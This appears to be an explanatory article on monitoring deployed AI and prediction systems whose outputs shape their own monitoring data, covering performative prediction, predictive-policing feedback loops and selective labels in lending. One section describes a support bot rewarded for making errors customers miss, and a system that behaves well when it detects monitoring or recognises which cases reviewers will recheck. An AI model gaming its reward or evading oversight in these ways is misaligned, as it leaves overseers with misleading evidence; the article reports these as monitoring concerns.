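# When a deployed AI changes the data used to monitor it

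## How a deployed system can change the evidence about itself

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after it has gone into use. Developers also test systems before release, but mostly under controlled conditions, and a system can behave differently once real customers, patients or drivers depend on it. The organisations running these systems therefore log what each system does, collect ratings and complaints from the people who deal with it, and record what happens afterwards. A monitoring signal is any recorded quantity that overseers use to judge a deployed system, such as an error rate, a user rating or a log entry.

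Monitoring deployed AI is a young practice. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST, and found that the field still lacks tested methods and a common vocabulary. They write that overseers monitor to confirm that a system works as expected in the real world, to catch unforeseen outputs, and to find out what else changes when an organisation puts AI into a new setting. The gaps they list include research on the feedback between AI systems and the people who use them.

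Most monitoring assumes that the system being monitored does not affect the data used to monitor it. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that proposals to monitor machine learning with statistical process control largely assume an algorithm that does not interact with its environment. Statistical process control is a family of methods for detecting when a process has gone wrong. The analyst picks a statistic, sets a limit and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses it. Yet organisations often install algorithms to change something. A hospital that buys a model to predict which patients will soon be readmitted hopes that its staff will act on the predictions and that fewer patients will return.

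### The recording rate

A dashboard can show a falling failure rate while the true rate rises. In an invented example, a company's support bot gets 100 of 1,000 customer tickets wrong. The company learns of a mistake only when the customer reopens the ticket, and customers reopen 50 of the 100, so the dashboard shows a failure rate of 5%. The company then releases a version that writes more persuasively. It gets 150 of 1,000 tickets wrong, but its wrong answers are so convincing that customers reopen only 15. The dashboard now shows 1.5%, although the true rate has risen from 10% to 15%.

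The recording rate is the share of real failures that reach the monitoring signal. It was 50% for the old bot and is 10% for the new one, and it links the dashboard to the truth by an identity:

$$\text{measured failure rate} = \text{true failure rate} \times \text{recording rate}$$

So 5% is 10% × 50%, and 1.5% is 15% × 10%. The true failure rate rose by half, the recording rate fell to a fifth of what it had been, and 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which is why the figure on the dashboard dropped by 70%. (The identity supposes that every recorded failure is real. If customers also reopen tickets that the bot answered correctly, those false alarms come on top.)

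From the dashboard alone, the company knows only that the true failure rate is at least 1.5%, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. To learn more, it has to look for failures without relying on customers to notice them. If staff recheck 200 randomly chosen tickets, they will find about 30 errors, or 15% give or take 5 percentage points, which rules out 1.5%. This does not prove that the new bot is worse than the old one, since a similar sample of the old bot's tickets would turn up about 20 errors and a difference of ten could be chance. The recheck also needs reviewers who are not misled by the bot's persuasive answers.

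Nobody knows the recording rate of most real complaint channels. One participant in the NIST workshops expected that users would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. Rao and colleagues note that people may not report problems when reporting is a burden or when they don't know they can. For generative AI in health, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes complaints and reports of serious incidents as unlikely to be enough on their own, and recommends that developers and health organisations actively look for failures too. A low recording rate would do little harm to the trend if it stayed constant, but the trend becomes unreliable when the system changes that rate.

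### Records, people and outcomes

A system can change the data used to monitor it by affecting the records, the people who react to it, or the outcomes themselves.

A deployed system can change the records used to monitor it whenever it writes the log or its output determines which cases get an entry. Feng and colleagues trace this problem to 1983 work on diagnostic tests. A test result influences whether a patient gets a biopsy, and without the biopsy nobody learns whether the test was right. If doctors order biopsies only after a positive test, they will discover its false alarms but hardly any of the cancers it missed, so the test will seem to miss few cancers. Banks have a similar gap in their data because they see repayments only from the applicants they accepted. Statisticians call this selective labels.

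People can alter the data even when every record is accurate. The support bot's customers did this when they stopped reopening tickets. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes how bank customers may change their payment patterns because a model scores them, which breaks the correlations the model learned from earlier customers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care and exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview. An algorithm's reputation might also lead patients to join or leave a hospital, so the hospital would be judging its model on a different population from the one it started with.

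Outcomes are the hardest of these to think about, because the records can be complete and accurate and still mislead. For example, a bank may charge an applicant a higher interest rate because its model rates them as likely to default. If the higher rate strains the borrower's finances and the borrower defaults, the model's prediction is recorded as correct, even though it helped cause the default. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a hospital gives extra care to a patient whom its model expects back within the month, and the patient stays well. That prediction is then recorded as wrong.

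In both cases, the records lack the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same person if the bank or the hospital had acted differently. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine learning in practice, notes that this outcome may never be known in clinical settings and describes one substitute. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and the hospital compares them with the predictions of its imaging AI. According to the review, these substitute labels can also be wrong. And if the radiologist saw the AI's output before writing the report, the labels are still subject to the AI's influence, which the substitute was supposed to avoid.

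Rechecking a random sample worked for the support bot, but it does not help here because the borrower really did default. The system can change the true failure rate even when the recording rate is 100%, and no one can tell from the recorded data alone which failures the system predicted and which it caused.

### Side effects, learned effects and deliberate acts

So far nothing has been assumed about why the support bot became persuasive, and the reason makes a difference.

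If the company only wanted friendlier prose, the drop in reopened tickets is a side effect that nobody sought and nothing in the training selected for. In the same sense, congestion is a side effect of a navigation app when drivers follow its directions onto a clear road and clog it.

Or perhaps the company trained the bot by rewarding versions that produced few reopened tickets. A bot can earn that reward by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that customers don't notice, and training that counts only reopened tickets rewards both in the same way. Persuasiveness is then a learned effect, one that exists because training rewarded it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the general pattern as a difference between learning and steering. A model can achieve a low error by fitting the world as it is, which is learning, or by pushing the world towards a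 state in which its errors are smaller, which is steering.

Some training methods do not reward steering. The essay *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* contrasts a predictor that maximises its score, including through its own influence on the world, with one that picks the best answer while treating the world's response as given. The second predictor still influences the world, but that influence is not optimised, so any effect it has on the monitoring signal is a side effect.

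A deliberate act is something a system does because of the effect it will have on its overseers. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as a barrier to monitoring, citing warnings that a system might behave well when it detects monitoring and pursue other aims when detection is unlikely. One workshop participant asked how to tell whether a model is trying to subvert its own monitoring. Rao and colleagues report such behaviour as a concern in the field but do not estimate how often it happens.

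A log with 15 reopened tickets could reflect a side effect, a learned effect or a deliberate act, and an overseer usually can't tell which from the log alone. But they call for different responses. A side effect will probably stay about the same size until somebody changes the product, whereas more training on reopened tickets is likely to enlarge a learned effect. Deliberate acts are worse because the system may adapt to the check. For example, rechecking random tickets could fail if the bot can recognise which tickets the reviewers will see.

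### Performative prediction

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcomes or behaviour it aims to predict. Concern about this effect goes back at least to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would itself cause economic activity and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a square, plotting the forecast from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome it causes from 0 to 1 up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast.

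Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Standard theory treats data as draws from a fixed distribution. Their framework replaces it with a distribution map, $D(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a model and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that appears once somebody has deployed that model. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

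$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution, and this is where learning and steering come from. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the models available. A performatively stable model, $\theta_{PS}$, meets a different condition, which neither implies optimality nor follows from it:

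$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A stable model is the best fit for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An organisation can verify stability by retraining on the data it currently collects and checking whether the new model does any better. Optimality is much harder to verify, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, because the organisation would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. The incoming data never contradict the model, though a better one may exist.

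Organisations commonly deal with changing data by retraining repeatedly. This converges on a single stable model if the data shift only a little when the model changes, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The guarantee requires the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters (with curvature at least $\gamma$) and its gradient to vary smoothly with the data (at a rate of at most $\beta$). If $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the distribution moves per unit of change in the parameters, retraining converges when $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If any of these assumptions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

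Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Performativity can occur even when nobody targets the measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that drivers who follow a route prediction can make it inaccurate without meaning to manipulate it.

The framework compares deployed models with one another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) observes that it has no case in which there is no model. The framework therefore does not define the effect of deploying a model rather than none, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what deployment did.

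### A biased coin

An example from the 2020 paper makes these definitions concrete. Each person has a feature $X$, which is either +1 or −1, and an outcome $Y$, which either happens or doesn't. The chance that it happens is

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)X$$

Here $\mu$ is the part of the link between feature and outcome that does not depend on the model, and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly outcomes follow the model. The model predicts a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta X$, and its loss is the squared error.

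Take retraining first. While a model with parameter $\theta_k$ is in use, the true chance is $\tfrac{1}{2} + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta_k)X$. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the true chance, so retraining sets the next parameter to $\mu + \varepsilon\theta_k$. The process comes to rest when the old and new parameters agree, that is, when $\theta = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, which gives the stable point

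$$\theta_{PS} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For the optimum, the distribution has to move along with the model. The average squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the prediction and the true chance:

$$PR(\theta) = \left[\tfrac{1}{4} - (\mu+\varepsilon\theta)^2\right] + \left[\mu + \varepsilon\theta - \theta\right]^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

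If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this is smallest at $\theta_{PO} = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the stable point is 0.143 and the optimum is 0.25. An organisation that starts at $\theta = 0$ and keeps retraining passes through 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139 and settles at 0.143, so it never reaches the optimum.

| Model | Predicted for X = +1 | Observed for X = +1 | Average squared error |
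|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| Stable, θ = 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

Suppose an overseer checks calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The stable model passes perfectly, since it predicts 64.3% for the group with $X = +1$ and the overseer observes 64.3%. But the rate in that group would be 60% under $\theta = 0$, a model that predicts 50% for everybody. Deploying the stable model therefore raises the rate by 4.3 points, and the calibration check does not reveal this effect.

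The optimal model fails the check. Its prediction is 7.5 points too high, yet its average error is lower because it pushes the two groups further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Neither the check nor the average error measures which model is better for the people concerned. If $Y$ is a loan default, for example, the model with the smallest error also has the most defaults in the group $X = +1$.

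Stricter calibration tests do not fix this. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find, with a reasonable amount of computation, predictions that shape outcomes and still pass such tests, even when the tests check many subgroups at once. Someone who saw only the resulting data might conclude that the model predicted outcomes very well without influencing them. Yet the same predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, suppose outcomes follow forecasts exactly, so that a forecast of 30% brings about a 30% chance. Every forecast is then calibrated. A forecaster who predicts 50% for everybody passes every calibration test, even though the average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this case. Predicting 100% for everybody would reduce the error to zero.

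### Varying the predictions

Measuring a model's effect on outcomes generally requires varying its predictions independently of the people who receive them. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) explain in *Actions Have Consequences* that comparing existing cases is not enough, because people with high scores already differ from people with low scores, and their outcomes would differ even if the scores had no influence. The paper's method instead assigns predictions at random and tests whether outcomes differ between the resulting groups.

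How many people this takes depends mostly on the size of the effect. In the simplest setting they analyse, the outcome depends on the prediction alone. If $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the rates of the outcome under the two predictions, and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average of the two, the minimum number of people in each group works out as

$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2\,\bar{\alpha}\,(1-\bar{\alpha})}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}$$

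for a test at the usual 5% significance level. Put in the coin's 60% and 64.3%, and the answer is about 980 people per group. Even that is optimistic, since at this size the expected difference only just reaches significance and a test would miss it about half the time. An effect half as large needs roughly four times as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for settings where the effect is too small to detect with the people available, and in medicine or lending the limit may be ethical before it is financial. Assigning a prediction at random can mean assigning a treatment at random.

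### When the trial group and the public react differently

Companies often test a system on some of their users before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what such a trial can show if both the trial users and the wider population react to the predictions. In the worst case, the trial users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. Their example is a routing app that looks accurate in a San Francisco trial because drivers there trust it and behave as predicted. The company then releases it to the whole Bay Area, where drivers defy the predictions. Retraining during the trial makes this worse because it fits the model more closely to drivers who already behave as it predicts.

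Rodemann and colleagues prove upper bounds on how badly a model can generalise from a sample that has reacted to it. The bounds grow with the share of the sample that reacted. Collecting more data shrinks the part of the bound that depends on this share to zero only if the share also shrinks to zero. The bounds can be large, but they do not show how often large errors occur.

German labour-market records on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 illustrate the point. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded characteristic. For a model that predicts who stays unemployed, the error on the wider population could exceed the error on this altered sample by up to 0.3, with 95% confidence. That is a large gap, because the error is measured in logarithmic loss, and a model that gives everybody 50% scores 0.69. Only 0.01 of the 0.3 comes from the limited size of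 the sample, and the rest comes from the 3% who changed. The calculation treats all those changes as responses to predictions, which the records cannot confirm, and it assumes very little about how people react, so the real gap may well be far smaller.

A job centre therefore faces a trade-off, because the more clients it helps based on the model, the weaker the guarantee their data can provide about the model's accuracy for new people. Rodemann and colleagues find that the guarantee is tightest for the model from before any retraining. The altered data are still worth keeping because each round shows how many people reacted, which helps to estimate how strongly everybody else will react.

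## Crime forecasts and loan filters: outcomes recorded only where the system acts

Predictive policing uses statistical software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The idea caught on in the late 2000s, when Los Angeles police chief William Bratton began working with US federal officials on forecasts, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. In the place-based version, the software ranks small areas of a city by predicted crime, and commanders send patrols to the highest-ranked areas. The offences that patrols record there go into the training data for the next forecast, and they also look like proof that the last forecast was right.

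Some police records are not affected by this loop. When a resident phones about a burglary, the police learn of it wherever they are patrolling. But when officers find drugs during a street search, they create a record that would not exist if they had patrolled somewhere else. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls the burglary a reported incident and the drug find a discovered one.

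PredPol, one of the best-known forecasting programs, borrows its formula from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is a steady background rate, and each past incident in the area, at time $t_i$, raises the rate by an amount that fades over time. The size of the increase depends on $\theta$, and how quickly it fades depends on $\omega$. The formula doesn't account for how many officers were in the area to record incidents.

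### The Oakland simulation

Measuring how far police records depart from actual crime requires an estimate of crime that does not rely on those records. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, made one for drug use in Oakland, California. They combined a synthetic population (an artificial set of residents that matches the city's real demographics) with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users live in each grid square.

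The map of 2010 drug arrests showed clusters in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The map of estimated drug use looked very different, with use spread across the city and mostly following population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups.

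Up to this point, the simulated patrols had no effect on the data. In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed patrols would find 20% more crime in the squares they targeted, and added those extra incidents to the records used for later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted squares and the rest became larger than in a run without the extra incidents. The simulation shows that the algorithm doesn't correct for extra crime recorded because of patrols, but it doesn't measure how much real patrols add, since the 20% is an assumption.

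Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because an independent survey of drug use exists. About 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The location assumption would have to be badly wrong to explain a 200-fold gap, and the result about feedback does not depend on it. It is harder to answer The Markup's (2021) point that the study did not examine forecasts that a police force had actually received. Few independent studies have done so, because vendors have not released their raw data.

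### An urn for two districts

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the mix of colours represents the police's current estimate of where crime happens. Each day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and spends the day in the district of that colour.
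2. The officer comes across a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ in district A or $\lambda_B$ in district B.
3. If there was a crime, the officer records it and adds one more ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it is.

These assumptions are generous, because the officer finds crime at its true rate and treats both districts alike. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

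Suppose first that the two crime rates are equal, so patrols should split evenly. The urn has no tendency to return to an even split. If chance produces a few extra red balls early on, the officer visits A more often, which adds more red balls. In the long run, the share of red settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to end at any share between 0 and 100%. With ten of each, it ends within 11 percentage points of one half about two times in three. If the old records contain 20 incidents from A and 10 from B, A will receive two-thirds of the patrols on average, and collecting more data will not correct this.

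If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B's proper share of patrols is 11/21, or 52.4%. But in the long run, the urn sends every patrol to B with probability 1.

This happens because the number of records from a district depends on both its crime and its patrols. Suppose a police force starts by splitting its patrols evenly and bases each new split only on the latest batch of records. The first batch is accurate, with 52.4% of the records coming from B. Once patrols follow that split, B has more patrols as well as more crime recorded per patrol, so it supplies 54.8% of the next batch and 57.1% of the one after. Each round multiplies the ratio of B's patrols to the other district's by 1.1, and after 50 rounds B receives over 99% of the patrols.

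The urn itself changes far more slowly because it keeps every old ball. With these crime rates, the ratio of A's balls to B's is inversely proportional to the eleventh root of the number of B's balls, so cutting the ratio to a tenth would take 100 billion times as many B balls. No police force will ever reach that limit, so the practical danger depends on how quickly old records lose weight in a forecast. PredPol's formula gives recent incidents the most weight.

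When all patrols go to B, all discovered crime comes from B, so a forecast that places all crime there appears perfect. If all patrols had gone to A, the district with less crime, a forecast that places all crime in A would have appeared just as accurate. Both forecasts are performatively stable because retraining either model on the records it produces would leave it unchanged.

Calls from residents pull the urn back towards the truth. Let $w_d$ be the weight of discovered incidents in the data and $w_r$ the weight of reported ones, with $w_d + w_r = 1$, and suppose that residents report crime at its true rate. B's long-run share of patrols, $x$, then has to equal B's share of the new records:

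$$x = \frac{\lambda_B\,(w_d\,x + w_r)}{w_d\,[\lambda_A(1-x) + \lambda_B\,x] + w_r\,(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)}$$

With equal weights and crime rates of 10% and 11%, this gives 53.6% instead of 100%. The correct figure is 52.4%. The error is larger when the districts differ more, and Ensign and colleagues note that forecasts are most useful in those cases.

Residents also report crime at different rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports. The model predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report less often. So a police force that trains its forecasts only on reports can avoid the runaway loop and still send patrols to the wrong places.

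### Correcting for where the patrols went

To correct the data, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records from heavily patrolled districts. Suppose patrols visit district A on 90 days out of 100 and district B on 10, and both have a crime rate of 10%. The police can expect nine records from A and one from B. If they discard each record with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols, they drop 90% of A's records and 10% of B's. This leaves an average of 0.9 records for each district, correctly indicating that their crime rates are equal. To apply this correction in the urn model, the officer draws a second ball after each recorded crime and adds a new ball only if the two colours differ.

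Throwing away data is wasteful, and there is an equivalent method that keeps all of it. The police can divide each record by the probability that a patrol was there to make it. A's nine records become 9/0.9 = 10 and B's single record becomes 1/0.1 = 10, the number of crimes a patrol would have found in each district by going there every day. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and it goes back to a survey method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. If $y_i$ is what someone observed in case $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability of observing that case, the estimated total is

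$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{i\ \text{observed}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Ensign and colleagues tested their correction on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The top region had 609 recorded drug incidents, the second-highest had 379 and a region chosen at random had 7. Estimated drug use differed far less, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. The random region had 1/87 of the top region's records but nearly two-thirds of its estimated drug use. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, the uncorrected urn ended up sending all patrols to the top region. With the correction, the top region's share of patrols settled near its share of the estimated drug use in each pair of regions, which was 56.7% when paired with the second region and 61.0% when paired with the random one. The correction also worked on PredPol, although the forecasts remained noisy. It only requires filtering the discovered incidents before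 they reach the software.

Reweighting works only if each region's probability of a visit, $p_i$, is known and above zero. The simulated police meet this condition because they choose regions by a lottery with known odds. A real force that sends its cars to the 20 highest-ranked boxes on a map gives every other box no chance of a forecast-led patrol, and no weight can turn zero records into an estimate. Very small probabilities make estimates unstable, because a district with a 1% chance of a patrol gets a weight of 100, and one chance discovery will swing its estimate. Reweighting also doesn't correct bias in what officers do once they arrive. If they search more people per visit in A than in B, the corrected data will still show too much crime in A.

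### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

The main field evidence against biased forecasts comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which used data from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and a suggestion to patrol them when they had time. Each day's map came at random from either the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. The trial produced 510 usable days across the three divisions.

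The racial make-up of arrests was nearly the same under both kinds of map. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66.4% of arrests on analyst days and 67.3% on algorithm days. Total arrests did not differ significantly in any division, but arrests inside the boxes rose by about two-thirds or more on algorithm days, from 102 to 208 in Southwest. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this rise to the algorithm picking boxes with more crime, since arrests per recorded crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third.

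The random assignment is a strength. If the algorithm's maps had caused a big change in who was arrested on the day of use, the trial would probably have detected it. The trial had much less power inside the boxes because there were so few arrests there. Black people's share of those arrests in Southwest went from 70% to 76%, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

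The trial was not designed to find a feedback loop and could hardly have found one. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions. If patrols on algorithm days created extra records, the analysts would have seen them too, because they could use all the information the police had. A loop that built up over months would have affected both kinds of map and could have left no difference between them. The trial also had no comparison group of days without a map.

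The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which the police mostly learn about from victims, so its inputs would have weakened the loop in any case. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this and write that pessimism may be warranted if a force uses arrests or discretionary offences instead. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest, and could not say whether the arrests under both maps were equally biased.

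PredPol's founders conducted the Los Angeles study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The same report mentions other research from 2018, led by one of the founders, which found that Latino residents of Indianapolis would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents. That result is consistent with the one from Los Angeles, since a forecast can change whose neighborhoods are patrolled without changing the mix of people arrested.

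A feedback loop may also arise when an analyst uses a map of past crime. Semsar and colleagues replayed 300 days of crime in Baltimore under PredPol's formula and under simpler hot-spot maps, in eight settings. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and in some settings residents also reported 40% of all crimes. Feedback appeared under the hot-spot maps too. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and in some settings the loop directed extra patrols to White neighbourhoods rather than Black ones. So the direction of the bias can't be assumed in advance for a new city. However, the simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, so it starts from data that earlier patrols had already influenced.

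### Forecasts and audits in 2025 and 2026

*Predictive policing*, a paper on two Dutch systems, reports that the Netherlands was the first country to use predictive policing nationwide. The Dutch Crime Anticipation System divided the country into squares 125 metres wide. For each square, it counted recent incidents of a given type and the known suspects living nearby, and estimated the chance of another incident. The police phased it out from 1 December 2025, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry, which also warns that an absence of reports does not always mean an area needs no extra police. The count of suspects could also have fed earlier police work back into the forecast, because people become known suspects only after the police identify them.

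In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, the Dutch justice minister told parliament why the system was ended (Van Weel, 2026). He wrote that its exact operational value was unclear after ten years of use, that its criteria no longer met current standards, and that fixing it would cost more than it was worth. He added that the results of preventive measures are generally hard to measure. When a patrol prevents a burglary, the records look the same as if nobody had planned one.

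The Avon and Somerset police force in England built at least 23 models, several of which score people rather than places. For their 2026 investigation, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the models and gave the scores to the auditing firm Eticas. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision, meaning that a high proportion of the people they flagged were wrongly flagged. One burglary model's precision stayed below 10% for over three years, although the force says it never deployed that model. Outside reviewers who had earlier examined two models related to child exploitation could not find the source code or a list of the variables.

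The force's latest figures for its model of known offenders look better. About three in four of the people the model flags go on to offend, and it identifies one in three of those who offend. But the police can count only the offences they know about. If officers watch flagged people more closely, they will record more of those people's offences, which raises the first figure. If they watch everyone else less, they will fail to record some offenders the model missed, which raises the second. An auditor who sees only these figures cannot tell how much the changes in policing have raised them.

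Oversight elsewhere in England and Wales is limited. Police and justice agencies there use at least 27 AI tools, as Statewatch's *England and Wales* reported in August 2026. Police forces apparently will not have to complete the government's planned register of such tools. The UK government has also asked developers for a real-time map of where knife crime is likely to occur.

Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol programme that uses software to analyse number-plate records and flag drivers whose travel patterns look suspicious, so that officers can pull them over. If an officer searches a flagged car, the agency learns whether the suspicion was justified, but it does not find out whether any of the drivers it let pass were smuggling. It therefore cannot tell from the number of successful stops how many smugglers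 the software missed.

### Selective labels

A bank has the reverse problem, because it gets no repayment data on applicants its model rejects. It records every default on the loans it makes, but it can't tell which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this selective-labels problem for machine learning in 2017, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts. The problem arises wherever an earlier decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

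Medical researchers encountered this problem decades earlier and called it verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a cancer, and a test detects 80 of them but wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors take a biopsy from everyone who tests positive and from a random tenth of those who test negative. They confirm the 80 detected cancers but find only 2 of the 20 missed ones, so the test appears to catch 98% of cancers (80 of 82) when it actually catches 80%. The healthy patients who get a biopsy include 90 who tested positive and only 81 who tested negative, so the test appears to be right about 47% of healthy patients when it is actually right about 90%.

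Both errors are easy to correct because the doctors biopsied a random tenth of the patients who tested negative. Each of those biopsies represents ten patients, so the 2 missed cancers become 20 and the 81 healthy patients become 810. The doctors couldn't make this correction if they biopsied no one who tested negative.

### Approving refused applicants at random

Consider an invented lender with 10,000 applicants. Its model refuses 2,000 of them, of whom 1,600 would have repaid.

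| Decision | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Does the lender see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8,000 | 7,760 | 240 | Yes |
| Refused | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | No |

The lender's dashboard shows a default rate of 3%, or 240 of 8,000 loans. The lender can't tell how many of the 2,000 refused applicants would have repaid.

This dashboard makes excessive caution look like an improvement. Suppose the lender tightens its rules and refuses another 1,000 applicants, of whom 80 would have defaulted. The default rate falls from 3% to 2.3%, but the dashboard does not show the 920 refused applicants who would have repaid.

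To find out about the refused, the lender has to approve some of them. It picks 5% of the 2,000 at random and gives them loans on its ordinary terms. Of these 100 borrowers, about 80 repay. Each had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each counts for 20 people, and 80 × 20 recovers the 1,600. The 95% margin of error on the repayment rate is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.08$$

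or 8 percentage points, so the lender can say that between about 1,440 and 1,760 of the refused would have repaid. It can also use the 100 loans to compare different models. The 8,000 approved applicants with a weight of 1 and the 100 test borrowers with a weight of 20 together represent all 10,000 people who applied.

About 20 of the 100 test loans default, compared with 3 of every 100 ordinary loans. If the lender earns 500 dollars on a loan that is repaid and loses 3,000 on a default, it earns 40,000 from the 80 borrowers who repay and loses 60,000 on the 20 who default. The net cost of 20,000 dollars is about 0.6% of the 3.16 million it makes on its regular loans. The default rate on the dashboard also rises slightly, to 3.2%, so a manager whose bonus depends on it has a reason to oppose the test. The borrowers who default may also end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

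At these prices the lender could be right to turn down the whole group even though 80% of them would repay. It breaks even only when 85.7% of a group repays, and the range from 72% to 88% includes that figure. A test with 400 loans would narrow the margin to 4 points and settle the question, but 80 of those loans would default. The applicant and the lender therefore mean different things by "wrongful refusal", but both need to know the group's repayment rate.

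A lender can reduce the losses by testing fewer of the applicants it considers riskiest. Suppose the refused applicants are 1,000 near misses, of whom 900 would repay, and 1,000 riskier applicants, of whom 700 would. Approving 90 of the near misses and 10 of the others reduces the expected defaults from 20 to 12. But each of the 10 then represents 100 people, and the margin of error grows from 8 points to about 15. If the lender approves none of the riskier applicants, it avoids a few more defaults but learns nothing about half of the people it refuses.

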